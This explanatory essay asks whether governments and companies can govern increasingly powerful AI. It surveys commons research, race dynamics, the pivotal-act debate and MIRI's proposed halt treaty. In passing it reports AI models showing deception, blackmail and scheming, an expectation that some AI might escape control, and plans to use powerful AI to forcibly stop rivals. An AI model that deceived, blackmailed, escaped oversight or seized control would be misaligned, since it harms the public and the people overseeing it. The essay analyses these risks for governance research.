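# Can human institutions govern themselves as AI becomes powerful, and how the answer changes research priorities

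## The question and the terms it needs

A small number of companies and governments decide how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gets built and used. AI governance is the field that studies those decisions and tries to improve them. Much of the field depends on whether the institutions that run human affairs can control this technology, and their own conduct with it, well enough to avoid disaster. People who agree about the dangers of AI give very different answers to this question. Some expect governments to see the danger and act, as they have on other dangers. Others expect governments to race each other, notice too late, or escape their citizens' control. Anyone who plans to work on AI's risks assumes some answer, even if they don't state it.

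### Five terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people act together. In a public library, for example, the staff and readers change over the years, but the rules about who may borrow a book and for how long mostly stay the same. Governments, companies, courts, standards bodies and treaties are institutions too.

Self-governance is the ability of a group to make, enforce and revise rules for its own conduct without an outside ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in 2009 for her work on how groups do this. The Nobel Prize's *Economic governance*, a summary for general readers, describes irrigation in Nepal, where farmers long shared water from small dams of stone, mud and trees. The dams needed constant repair, so upstream farmers depended on the labour of downstream farmers and had a reason to leave them water. Then the government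 and foreign donors built concrete dams in several places. These needed little upkeep, so upstream farmers took more than their share, and the total harvest was often lower than around the primitive dams. Ostrom did not conclude that users always govern best. In the Texas and Oklahoma oilfields of the 1930s, common ownership of the pools caused massive waste.

An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant gains by changing course alone. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them has to stand too. If everyone sat, they would all see just as well and be more comfortable, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. Standing is therefore a bad equilibrium, meaning that it leaves everyone worse off than another outcome they could reach together.

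A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion or plan. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017) turned this idea into a method in which people who disagree find a belief that both their conclusions depend on and investigate that instead. In a related guide, *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Barbra and Alex disagree about whether people should drink tea. Barbra objects because she thinks tea causes cancer. She would drop her objection if it didn't, and Alex would stop defending tea if it did, so they can investigate whether tea causes cancer instead of arguing about whether people should drink it.

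Strategic prioritisation means deciding which problems and research directions should get scarce people, money and time. A town council does this when it can afford a flood wall or a second fire engine, but not both. The choice depends partly on how likely floods and fires are, and partly on what others will do without being asked. If the next town reliably sends its own engine to help with fires, the flood wall looks better.

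### Four abilities, at three scales

Whether institutions can govern themselves is several questions, because a group that governs itself has to notice a danger, agree on a response, keep to it, and correct its mistakes. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) reviews research on fisheries, forests and other shared resources and gives a very similar list. Its cases show how each ability works or fails.

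- Noticing failed in Canada's northern cod fishery. Officials treated several distinct populations as a single stock and relied on catches from offshore. Inshore fishers were landing smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official estimates. The government kept the limits generous, and the fishery collapsed.
- Agreement came on the Mississippi after engineers, landowners, environmental groups and academics had built a shared model of the river and tested it against past data. Most of them trusted the model, and they settled on a way to manage the river with far less conflict than before.
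- Maine's lobster fishers made their rules stick. They had shaped the rules themselves, and they largely obeyed them. Fishers of cod and similar species in the same state lived under top-down rules that rested on models they did not believe, and compliance was fairly low.
- Correction was part of the bargain in a 1994 American rule on the by-products of disinfecting water. The negotiators reached an interim agreement, and within it they promised to collect new data and reconsider.

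Dietz and colleagues add infrastructure to the list because tools change what a group can enforce. For example, private property on grazing land was expensive to defend until barbed wire made it cheap.

With AI, noticing means learning that a system can do serious harm while there is still time to act. Agreeing means that rival developers, or rival states, settle on a limit. Making it stick means catching whoever breaks the limit and imposing a serious penalty. Correcting means rewriting a rule when changes in the technology have made it outdated. Failing at any one of these can be enough to make the whole effort fail. Early warning is little use to governments that cannot agree, and a treaty that every country obeys can still do harm if it bans the wrong thing and nobody can amend it.

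The answer may also differ between a company, a state and the world. Inside a company, a chief executive can end a quarrel by deciding it. Oliver Williamson, the economist who shared Ostrom's prize, held that this easy way of settling conflict is a main reason large firms exist, and that it also gives bosses the chance to abuse their authority. A state has courts and police, but the world as a whole has nothing of comparable reach, and Dietz and colleagues name the difficulty of punishing violators as a major problem for international agreements. Competence at one level can even make things worse at the next, because a well-run company, or a state that firmly directs its AI industry, is a stronger competitor in a race that would be better called off.

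Still, scale alone doesn't determine whether governance works. Ozone depletion and climate change are both global problems, and before countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the gases that destroy the ozone layer were building up faster than carbon dioxide. By 2003 their concentration had roughly levelled off, while international efforts had not yet had any effect on carbon dioxide. Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make governing easier: people can monitor the resource cheaply, things change at a moderate pace, members of the group meet often and know one another, they can keep outsiders out at low cost, and they support enforcement. Few settings meet all five. AI clearly fails on pace, but it may do better on acquaintance, since there are few leading developers and their staff move in the same circles.

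### From a 2009 remark to a live question

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In a 2009 online exchange about letting many AI systems keep one another in check, he considered what political or competitive arrangement could make rival AIs safer than getting a single system right. He answered "None", and compared the question to asking how to move one's legs so as to "walk faster than a jet plane". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, quoted the remark in *Elites and AI* (2013) as a sign of extreme doubt that political elites would manage AI properly. A reader objected that this did not follow. The objection is fair, because the remark is about rival AIs, and someone could agree with it and still trust human governments to keep them from being built.

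Muehlhauser had put the question about people directly a few weeks earlier. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, wanted to know whether the world's leading decision-makers would cope without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought necessary. He set out a case for hope whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. It goes roughly like this:

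1. If visible signals come before human-level AI, elites will probably take safety measures. Governments have dealt with the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change, and AI gives leaders a more selfish reason to act than climate change does.
2. Visible signals probably will come first. New ideas in AI tend to need years of tinkering, and performance in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly risen smoothly.
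3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, the creation of AI will go fine. Leaders can find good experts by crude markers such as Nobel Prizes, developers can use early AIs to help solve the safety problem, and arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser offered this for the sake of argument. He said that it was not deductively valid and that Shulman might not endorse the details. He was not much comforted by it. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, which undercuts the step from signals to measures. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and he expected whatever measures elites did take to fall short. Another weakness is that the argument contains little about enforcement. It covers arms races in a single phrase, even though leaders in a race may see the danger, want to stop, and still carry on.

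Muehlhauser then gathered opinions with the help of two MIRI interns. The opinions show where people disagree but not how common each view is, because, as he warned, the sample represented no particular group. His own answer was "probably not".

One disagreement is over whether smaller, earlier AI failures would teach people what they need to know about a much larger one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected it to become clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and that researchers and governments would then turn to safety. Before each hard control problem, people would have met a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. Developers would also have strong economic reasons to improve control as long as it remained poor. The cryptographer Wei Dai was pessimistic even if progress was steady and control appeared to succeed. He thought some AI would eventually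 cross a threshold of intelligence and escape, and that any last-minute scramble by elites to slow things down would probably come too late. Christiano also saw risks, and listed what could go wrong in the same document that sketched his main scenario.

Contributors to the collection also disagree about incentives. Anna Salamon, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that somebody would have profited had Germany got the atomic bomb first and taken over the world, whereas nobody profits if an AI runs away and kills everyone, so everyone has reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In his example, the American and Chinese militaries each choose to build superhuman AI slowly, which is safer, or quickly. The United States may hurry to win if China goes slowly, or to avoid losing if China hurries. China has the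 same incentives, so both end up going fast though both would prefer that neither did, which is a bad equilibrium in the exact sense defined above. Miller saw a similar trap for private investors. If the world will end should a certain horse lose its race, a bet on that horse either pays off or stops mattering, so a gambler may as well put everything on it. Robin Hanson, also an economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and quite unlikely, without explaining why. Miller's argument does depend on each nation hoping for an obedient AI that would let it shut down its rivals' projects, whereas Salamon was considering a runaway AI, from which no nation gains.

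In *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (September 2013), MIRI tied the question to its own choice of work, asking what policy-makers' likely performance implied about how much effort AI risk should get compared with other concerns. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level ability.) Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for historical cases that resembled the invention of AGI. He set climate change aside because its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, and leaders have much less at stake personally. The 2008 financial crisis seemed more relevant because it hurt a very wide range of people, including many in power, who still failed to recognise the problem, coordinate and prevent it. Sinick, who had been one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection, called this a "small but significant challenge" to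 the view that policy-makers would succeed with AI. The evidence is thin, though, because he relied mainly on one book about 2008, and preventing that crisis would have taken coordination within one country, while AI may require it among many.

All of this treats safety as something that elites either secure or fail to secure. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch questioned what they would have to secure. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to try to do what the person or institution directing it wants. Critch argued that progress on this, which mostly concerns one person and one system, is "inadequate" for keeping humanity safe from AI, because the world will contain many people and many systems. Companies could deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that each serve their owner faithfully but whose conflicts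 do collateral damage to everyone else. Critch granted that the case of one person and one system is a good first step, but he objected that alignment researchers were repeating the field's old habit of building more capable systems and assuming that somebody would later fit them safely into society. If he is right, solving alignment would not settle whether human institutions can govern themselves as AI becomes powerful.

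By January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading company that sells AI, was asking the question too. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to gain almost unimaginable power and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems were mature enough to use it. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. He regards voluntary steps by companies as an easy decision, but wants government rules that bind everyone kept light until there is stronger evidence of concrete danger. That plan depends heavily on people noticing the danger and responding quickly. Amodei also reported that AI models had already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, while many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about and some denied that AI carried any risk. On his account, Shulman's prediction that there would be visible signals has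 held up better than the prediction that elites would act on them.

### Why a career or a budget can turn on the answer

A researcher who believes that only a world government with mass surveillance could stop companies from building dangerous AI will probably work on making the systems safe, since she expects them to be built anyway. If she then learns of a cheap way for countries to check one another's compliance with a limit, work on a treaty becomes a serious option, even though her skills and values haven't changed. A foundation faces the same choice with its grants. If institutions mainly fail to notice dangers, it should pay for tests that expose dangerous abilities. If they notice dangers but cannot agree on what to do, more tests will change little, and the money may do more good in diplomacy or in better tools for reaching collective decisions. If Shulman's argument for hope is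 sound, some of the money should go to problems unrelated to AI.

Five competing views of institutions could supply that belief. The first is that institutions are stuck in bad equilibria. The second is that governments can agree to slow AI down. The third, a calmer view, is that institutions will adapt to AI as they have adapted before. The fourth, which Critch and others hold, is that institutions will need new technical tools to manage AI. The fifth is that institutions will stop serving people as AI takes over the work and participation that made institutions depend on them. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether rivals have ever held back a technology they wanted, whether institutions react to AI dangers in time, and whether AI helps or harms the way groups make decisions.

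## The view that institutions are stuck in bad equilibria

Some people expect institutions to handle AI badly because they have failed at easier problems. Societies leave cheap, obvious improvements unmade for decades, often when nobody wants that result. These pessimists argue that if doctors, regulators and lawmakers cannot stop hospitals from feeding babies a harmful formula, the same kinds of people are unlikely to stop a profitable race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when an individual can hope to do better than established experts, gives the fullest account of why such failures last.

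### Three causes of lasting failure

In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky starts with a system he thinks works superbly, the short-term pricing of large companies' shares. Anyone who spots a systematic error in these prices can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the error, so he doesn't expect to find such errors. Most of society offers neither the reward nor the correction. Yudkowsky calls an equilibrium inadequate when people could live in a better and equally stable one but haven't reached it, and he traces this kind of failure to three causes.

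One cause is that decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had created too little money for years, costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The mistake could last because no one could profit by correcting it. The Bank's governors received no bonus when the economy improved. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it, and they had no power to change the policy.

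Another cause is unequal information. Some babies are born with bowels too short to digest food, and hospitals have to feed them through a vein. From 1961 the fat in that mixture came from soybean oil, which supplies very little of one fat that the body needs. Yudkowsky quotes a popular health book on a trial of fish oil as a replacement. Of 42 babies who switched to fish oil after soybean oil had damaged their livers, 4 died or needed a new liver, against 18 of 49 on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the better mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. People who knew this could raise the alarm, but the public had no good way to pick out the honest and important alarms among so many others. Yudkowsky compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't check for hidden faults won't pay full price even to an honest seller, so honest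 sellers leave and the remaining cars get worse.

The third cause, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is that everyone may be responding sensibly to everyone else in an arrangement that serves them all badly. Universities hire scientists who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists send their best work to those journals, which keeps them prestigious. Editors prefer discoveries to repetitions of old experiments, so researchers repeat too few experiments, though they often say repetition matters. A university that ignored prestige would end up with weaker staff, and a scientist who ignored it might not get hired. Better habits would be just as stable if everybody adopted them at once, but nobody can switch alone. A few editorial boards have managed it by resigning together and moving their field to a new journal. Yudkowsky thinks this rarely happens because scientists have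 no established custom for organising it.

All three causes were at work in the case of the babies. A large trial might have convinced doctors, but whoever ran it would have earned little credit for confirming someone else's result. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture could lose their job, and a hospital that allowed it could face a lawsuit.

Yudkowsky's causes explain how a failure can last, but not how often failures do last, and his book also includes failures that were fixed. He used to illustrate his point with infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins, which killed about 60,000 Americans a year. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing could halve these infections, but hospitals had ignored it for years. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals were adopting such precautions and infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. Shulman pointed out that a new health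 law had tied federal payments to reducing these infections, which probably helped. Deaths under anaesthesia fell about a hundredfold after the profession adopted monitoring standards. Incentives had changed there too, because patients often sued and an anaesthetist who ignored the standards was much more likely to lose in court. In both cases an outside authority, either a government that paid the bills or a court, created a financial reason to adopt the better practice. Companies and governments building AI answer to fewer such authorities, and a country answers to almost none.

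### The Bank of Japan example, corrected

The Japanese case seemed to offer a rare test of an argument about institutions. In 2013 Haruhiko Kuroda became governor of the Bank of Japan, under heavy pressure from the newly elected prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3% after allowing for inflation. He took this as confirmation that a lack of money had kept Japan producing far less than it could.

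In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no significant change in its trend after Kuroda took over the Bank of Japan. The Bank also failed to reach its 2% inflation target from 2013 to 2022, according to *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023).

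Barnett did not conclude that the Bank had been right to create so little money. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, replied that the new policy did raise output, pointing to rising share prices and very low unemployment. But he also thought that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. So the Bank probably made a mistake, but nobody has shown that it was nearly as large as the book describes.

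The correction most weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a careful outsider can tell when experts are wrong. He had presented Japan as a "cherry-picked" example of an outsider succeeding, and he had the basic facts about its economy wrong. The correction does not refute his account of incentives, because a committee that gains nothing from success can still make lasting mistakes. However, he had also written that it would be no surprise if such a committee turned out to be competent. Poor incentives alone never showed that the Bank was failing, and the correction removes most of the evidence that it was failing on a huge scale. Similarly, the argument that governments will mishandle AI because officials have little to gain from handling it well needs evidence of what governments have done in comparable cases.

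The Bank also changed its policy. Earlier governments had pressed it to create more money and it had refused, but Abe made the issue part of an election campaign and won. Whether or not the new policy was a good one, voters and politicians were able to change an institution that Yudkowsky had used as his example of a stuck one.

### Competition that destroys what competitors value

Most of the institutions Yudkowsky describes stay bad without getting worse. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) was more worried about situations that keep getting worse. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people are traditionally said to have sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the pressure that makes people give up what they love in order to compete.

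Alexander's clearest example is a population of rats on an island with plenty of food, who spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Rats who give up art to spend longer looking for food then raise more young, and after some generations there are no artists left. Any group that takes up art again dies out. The survivors are no better fed than before, because all their rivals gave up art too. Alexander sees the same pattern wherever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they care about. Some do it, the rest have to follow or lose, and eventually the sacrifice gives nobody an edge. A factory owner who would like to pay better wages can't if rivals would undercut him. Countries that would all prefer small armies keep large ones because their neighbours do.

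If this pressure were all there was, life would already be unbearable, and Alexander lists four things that hold it back:

- Spare resources let people get away with doing things that don't help them compete.
- Physical limits make some cruelty useless, since starved and exhausted workers produce little.
- Companies have to please customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters.
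- People can coordinate, which in his account takes an agreement and some means of enforcing it.

He expects technology to weaken most of these. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but that reason disappears when a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. Better communication might improve coordination, but the people who run governments also compete for votes and promotions, and can fall into traps of their own, so Alexander doubts that coordination will keep up. He hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition permanently.

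Alexander's examples show that the mechanism exists, but he picked them because they were traps, so they are weak evidence of how common traps are. The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume completely selfish people, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough for niceness to win. Other readers noticed that some traps can be escaped one person at a time. A scientist who praises colleagues with stricter methods and criticises sloppy ones loses little, and standards can rise gradually as others do the same. Alexander also suggested that a monarch stands above the competition, having already won it, but readers pointed out that monarchs stay in power only by satisfying generals and officials, and so have rivals and incentives like everyone else.

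### A race between two developers

Whether AI developers are in this kind of trap depends heavily on how bad each one thinks a disaster would be for itself. A small example with invented numbers shows exactly how.

Two developers each choose to go carefully or to go fast. The winner of the race gains 100, and a disaster costs each of them an amount D, measured on the same scale. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one goes fast, the fast one wins 90% of the time and the risk is 20%. If both go fast, each again has an even chance, and the risk is 25%. Nobody collects the prize after a disaster, so each developer can expect:

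payoff = (1 − risk) × chance of winning × 100 − risk × D

When both are careful and D is 100, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What they do | D = 100 | D = 300 | D = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 42.5 each | 32.5 each | 12.5 each |
| One fast, one careful | fast 52, careful −12 | fast 12, careful −52 | fast −68, careful −132 |
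| Both fast | 12.5 each | −37.5 each | −137.5 each |

At D = 100, a developer with a careful rival gets 52 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. With a fast rival, it gets 12.5 by going fast and −12 by being careful. Going fast is better either way, so both go fast and get 12.5 each, when both being careful would have given them 42.5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises won't help, because each developer does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does. The remedy is enforcement. If fines were certain to be imposed, one of just over 9.5 would stop a developer from cheating on a careful rival, and one of just over 24.5 would make being careful the better choice even against a fast rival. If inspectors catch only half of those who cheat, the fines have to be twice as large.

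At D = 300 a developer does best by matching its rival. Against a careful rival, being careful gives it 32.5 and going fast gives it 12. Against a fast rival, going fast gives it −37.5 and being careful gives it −52. Both careful and both fast are therefore equilibria, as they are whenever D lies between about 163 and 590. At D = 300 a developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that its rival will be. This threshold is 78% at D = 200 and 8% at D = 500, so the more the developers fear a disaster, the less they need to trust each other. The remedy in this range is assurance, and inspections that let each see what the other was doing might provide enough of it without any fines. Only this range fits Yudkowsky's strict sense of an inadequate equilibrium. He was frustrated by cases where people don't reach a better arrangement that is equally stable, but he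 didn't find it surprising that people fail to escape a prisoner's dilemma when nobody enforces an agreement.

If a developer would lose more than 590 in a disaster, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does. The danger is then that it underestimates the loss. A developer that would lose 700 but believes it would lose 100 will go fast, and so will its rival if it makes the same mistake. They need information, such as convincing evidence of what the technology can do.

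The less worried of two developers can lead the other to go fast too. Suppose one puts its loss at 100, the other puts its own at 300, and each knows the other's estimate. The first will go fast whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, does better to go fast as well. The disagreement between Salamon and Miller can also be read as one about D, which is very high for Salamon's runaway AI, while for Miller's rival governments the prize mattered more.

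Slight concern for a rival's payoff helps, but less than Nintil's reply suggests. If each developer gives its rival's payoff 5% of the weight it gives its own, the value of D at which care becomes stable falls from about 163 to about 143. At D = 100, that weight would have to be about 17% for a developer to match its rival's care.

Information also has a limit, because D covers only what the developers themselves stand to lose. A disaster could also hurt billions of people outside the race, so a company could understand the danger fully and still have a low D. This is the problem of decision-makers who don't benefit, and evidence alone won't solve it. Someone with the power to impose penalties has to act for the people outside the race.

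### The pivotal act

Some pessimists take the drastic view that if rivals cannot agree to stop and governments will not make them, then perhaps the first developer to build a powerful and safe AI should use it to stop everyone else. This would be a pivotal act, meaning a single decisive action, usually imagined as the work of one AI developer, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. It would not require the other developers to agree.

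Yudkowsky has argued that "There are no pivotal weak acts", in a passage that Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes with approval. He reasoned that stopping every other AI project on Earth takes a great deal of power, so an AI that could do it would be too powerful for weakness to keep it safe. Anyone who plans such an act must therefore trust a very capable AI before they use it.

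Earlier in 2022 Critch had published an attack on the idea, which he said he had heard from dozens of people. He set out their argument in three steps:

1. AI with broadly human-level ability could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects carry on, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one eventually.
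3. So the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force.

Critch accepted the first step and the second, but wanted the second to say that "the world allows" other projects to carry on, because the first group isn't the only party that could stop them. He therefore thought the conclusion didn't follow. Long before a company had such an AI, it would probably develop other surprising abilities and could show them to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

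He also argued that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that planned to overpower its competitors would have to hire people who were comfortable with that. Other organisations would stop trusting it, and its own staff would start to suspect one another as the team grew. If it did get a powerful AI, its people would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Staff would change jobs and talk, so competitors would learn of the plan and race harder. Critch said that at least a dozen people he had met were entirely serious about the idea, but that the successful AI companies did not seem to hold it. He didn't object to humanity having some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, only to AI developers preparing it.

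The race between two developers supports his point about racing. Suppose each expects the winner to shut the loser down, which lowers the loser's payoff by 100. At D = 300, where mutual care used to be stable, a developer with a careful rival now gets −15 by being careful and 4 by going fast. The value of D at which mutual care becomes stable rises from about 163 to about 427. The two developers had needed only some assurance about each other, but they are now in a prisoner's dilemma and need enforcement.

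The most influential reply came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He asked how a demonstration by an AI company was supposed to lead the world's governments to stop dangerous AI together, when the same governments had not banned gain-of-function research. In that research scientists make viruses more dangerous or more contagious in order to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas for controlling it, and its frightening results were public. Wentworth thought it should be the easier case as well, because everyone knows what a plague is and there is no giant industry pushing for the research. (An American presidential order did later move against it, but Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, counts 13 years of effort before that and notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia haven't followed.)

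One participant doubted the comparison, arguing that dangerous viruses threaten individuals more than governments, whereas an AI that could visibly overthrow a government would alarm the people running it. Another replied that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research, although he still expected no ban.

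Wentworth also argued that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without showing that they outweighed the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the years of intention that would have to come before it. Wentworth replied that aiming to act alone still made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. He was right that the two routes have to be compared and that Critch had not done so. But Wentworth gave no calculation for his ratio, and he didn't say how much he had allowed for other developers racing harder once they knew of the plan.

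That ratio also depends on the act falling short of conquest, which several people thought impossible. One argued that, the day after the company succeeded, every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild what they had lost in an even more hostile race. To prevent that, the company would need to be able to defeat every army and then govern, or persuade existing governments to obey it. An AI that could do all this safely seemed hardly easier to build than a fully aligned one, yet the plan's appeal was supposed to be that it didn't require full alignment. Wentworth replied that an act which let others rebuild wouldn't count as pivotal, and that military strength wasn't strictly necessary. His questioner thought the first reply confirmed the objection. Some defenders of pivotal acts agree that a large degree of control over the world is unavoidable, and object only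 that "taking over" makes it sound worse than it has to be.

The objection also applies to Critch's alternative. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that many companies and states could each contribute part of a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI. This would take longer to organise than a pivotal act, but it would happen in stages and cause less alarm. Yudkowsky asked what the "world global dictatorship" running the system would do to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than his own only because Critch had left it vague. He had a point, since any system that reliably stops everyone must act inside countries that would rather stay out. Still, states that build such a system together can negotiate its limits, inspect one another's part in it and change it when it goes wrong. Nobody outside the company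 could do any of that after a pivotal act, and the company would have had to get its AI right the first time.

Pessimism about institutions is a weaker reason to act alone than it first appears, because a company is an institution too. Its managers may not suffer the consequences of their mistakes, its staff know things their bosses don't, and its rivals can push it to rush. If those pressures are strong enough to make governments fail, a small group racing to build powerful AI has no obvious protection from them. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, later came to support an international treaty.

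## The view that governments can agree to slow AI down

MIRI came to support a treaty without becoming more hopeful about governments. For most of its history it worked on the mathematics of alignment and hoped to solve the problem before anyone built a dangerous system. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication now came ahead of research. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to finish in time, so it saw an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as the best remaining hope. It set up a team to work out how governments could enforce it.

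If alignment will almost certainly come too late, then racing ahead ends in disaster, so even a small chance of an enforced halt is very valuable. Someone who distrusts governments will think a halt less likely, but that doesn't make any other plan better. A mediocre institution could also enforce a halt more easily than it could regulate AI as it advances. Inspectors can count chips without understanding how an AI thinks, whereas a regulator who lets development continue has to judge whether each new system is safe. The case for a halt is much weaker for someone who expects alignment to go well on the present course, since a long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits.

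### Four ways the world could respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's new team, Barnett and Scher (2025) named four sources of catastrophe: people losing control of powerful AI, malicious groups misusing it, war between great powers, and a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. They also described four ways governments might respond to AI, each of which needs different things to go right.

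- In the Light-Touch scenario governments regulate little, much as they do today. This ends well only if AI turns out to be fairly easy to control and hard to misuse, and if rival countries stay calm as one of them pulls ahead.
- In the US National Project the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. It has to keep its lead despite spies and saboteurs, solve alignment in a hurry, and avoid provoking a war. Whoever runs the project must also refrain from using it to seize power.
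- Under the Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to wrecks any project that gets too far ahead. They must be able to see rival projects and damage them, and the attacks must not grow into a war.
- For the Off Switch and Halt, governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and later agree to use them. They need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are doing with them, and they need enough political will to act.

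Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt scenario, and consider the risk of catastrophe in the other three unacceptable. The US National Project is a pivotal act carried out by a state, with the same weaknesses as the corporate version. An off switch can win support from people who don't want a halt yet. A government that thinks AI is safe today may still want the ability to stop it in three years, and preparing chip records and training inspectors takes years.

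### A draft treaty

In November 2025 the same team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could go on using today's AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and put smaller runs under supervision. Owners of more than about 16 top-end chips would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor them.

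The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but the limit on training would not last without it. If researchers found a method that needed a hundredth of the computing power, a developer could build a forbidden system while staying under the limit. Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but they warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

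Rivals will sign only if they can catch each other cheating. Computing power is the most promising thing to check because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, it is easy to measure and only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors could verify how much computing power a site has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judges that countries could verify rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets. The report is much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices, which a treaty on military AI in general would have to cover, though a treaty on superintelligence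 can leave them out.

### How much power a halt needs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom makes a general case for enforcement on this scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, the technologies people have drawn have been useful or have done both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery instead of rare materials and huge factories.

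Bostrom hypothesised that, if invention continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its collective problems, and among billions of people a few will want to do terrible things. Bostrom thought that nobody had good grounds for ruling out the hypothesis, though he did not claim it was true.

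The remedy depends on who can do the damage. If anyone could destroy a city from a kitchen, governments would need policing good enough to catch almost every attempt. If only a few powerful actors could do it, but each had reason to, the world would need an authority that could hold states to an agreement. The race to superintelligence is now the second kind of problem, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. That may change. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander warned that once people can train dangerous AI on a university's hardware, no country could be sure that its rivals weren't hiding a few machines. Halting AI development would then need something like the policing that Bostrom described for a bomb anyone could make.

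Bostrom imagined such policing as a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyze the recordings, and officers would respond when it flagged something suspicious. He warned that building the tools of totalitarianism is risky even if nobody intends to use them. Yudkowsky's question to Critch about a "world global dictatorship" also applies to MIRI's own treaty, and Scher and colleagues list the danger of authoritarian abuse among the treaty's drawbacks.

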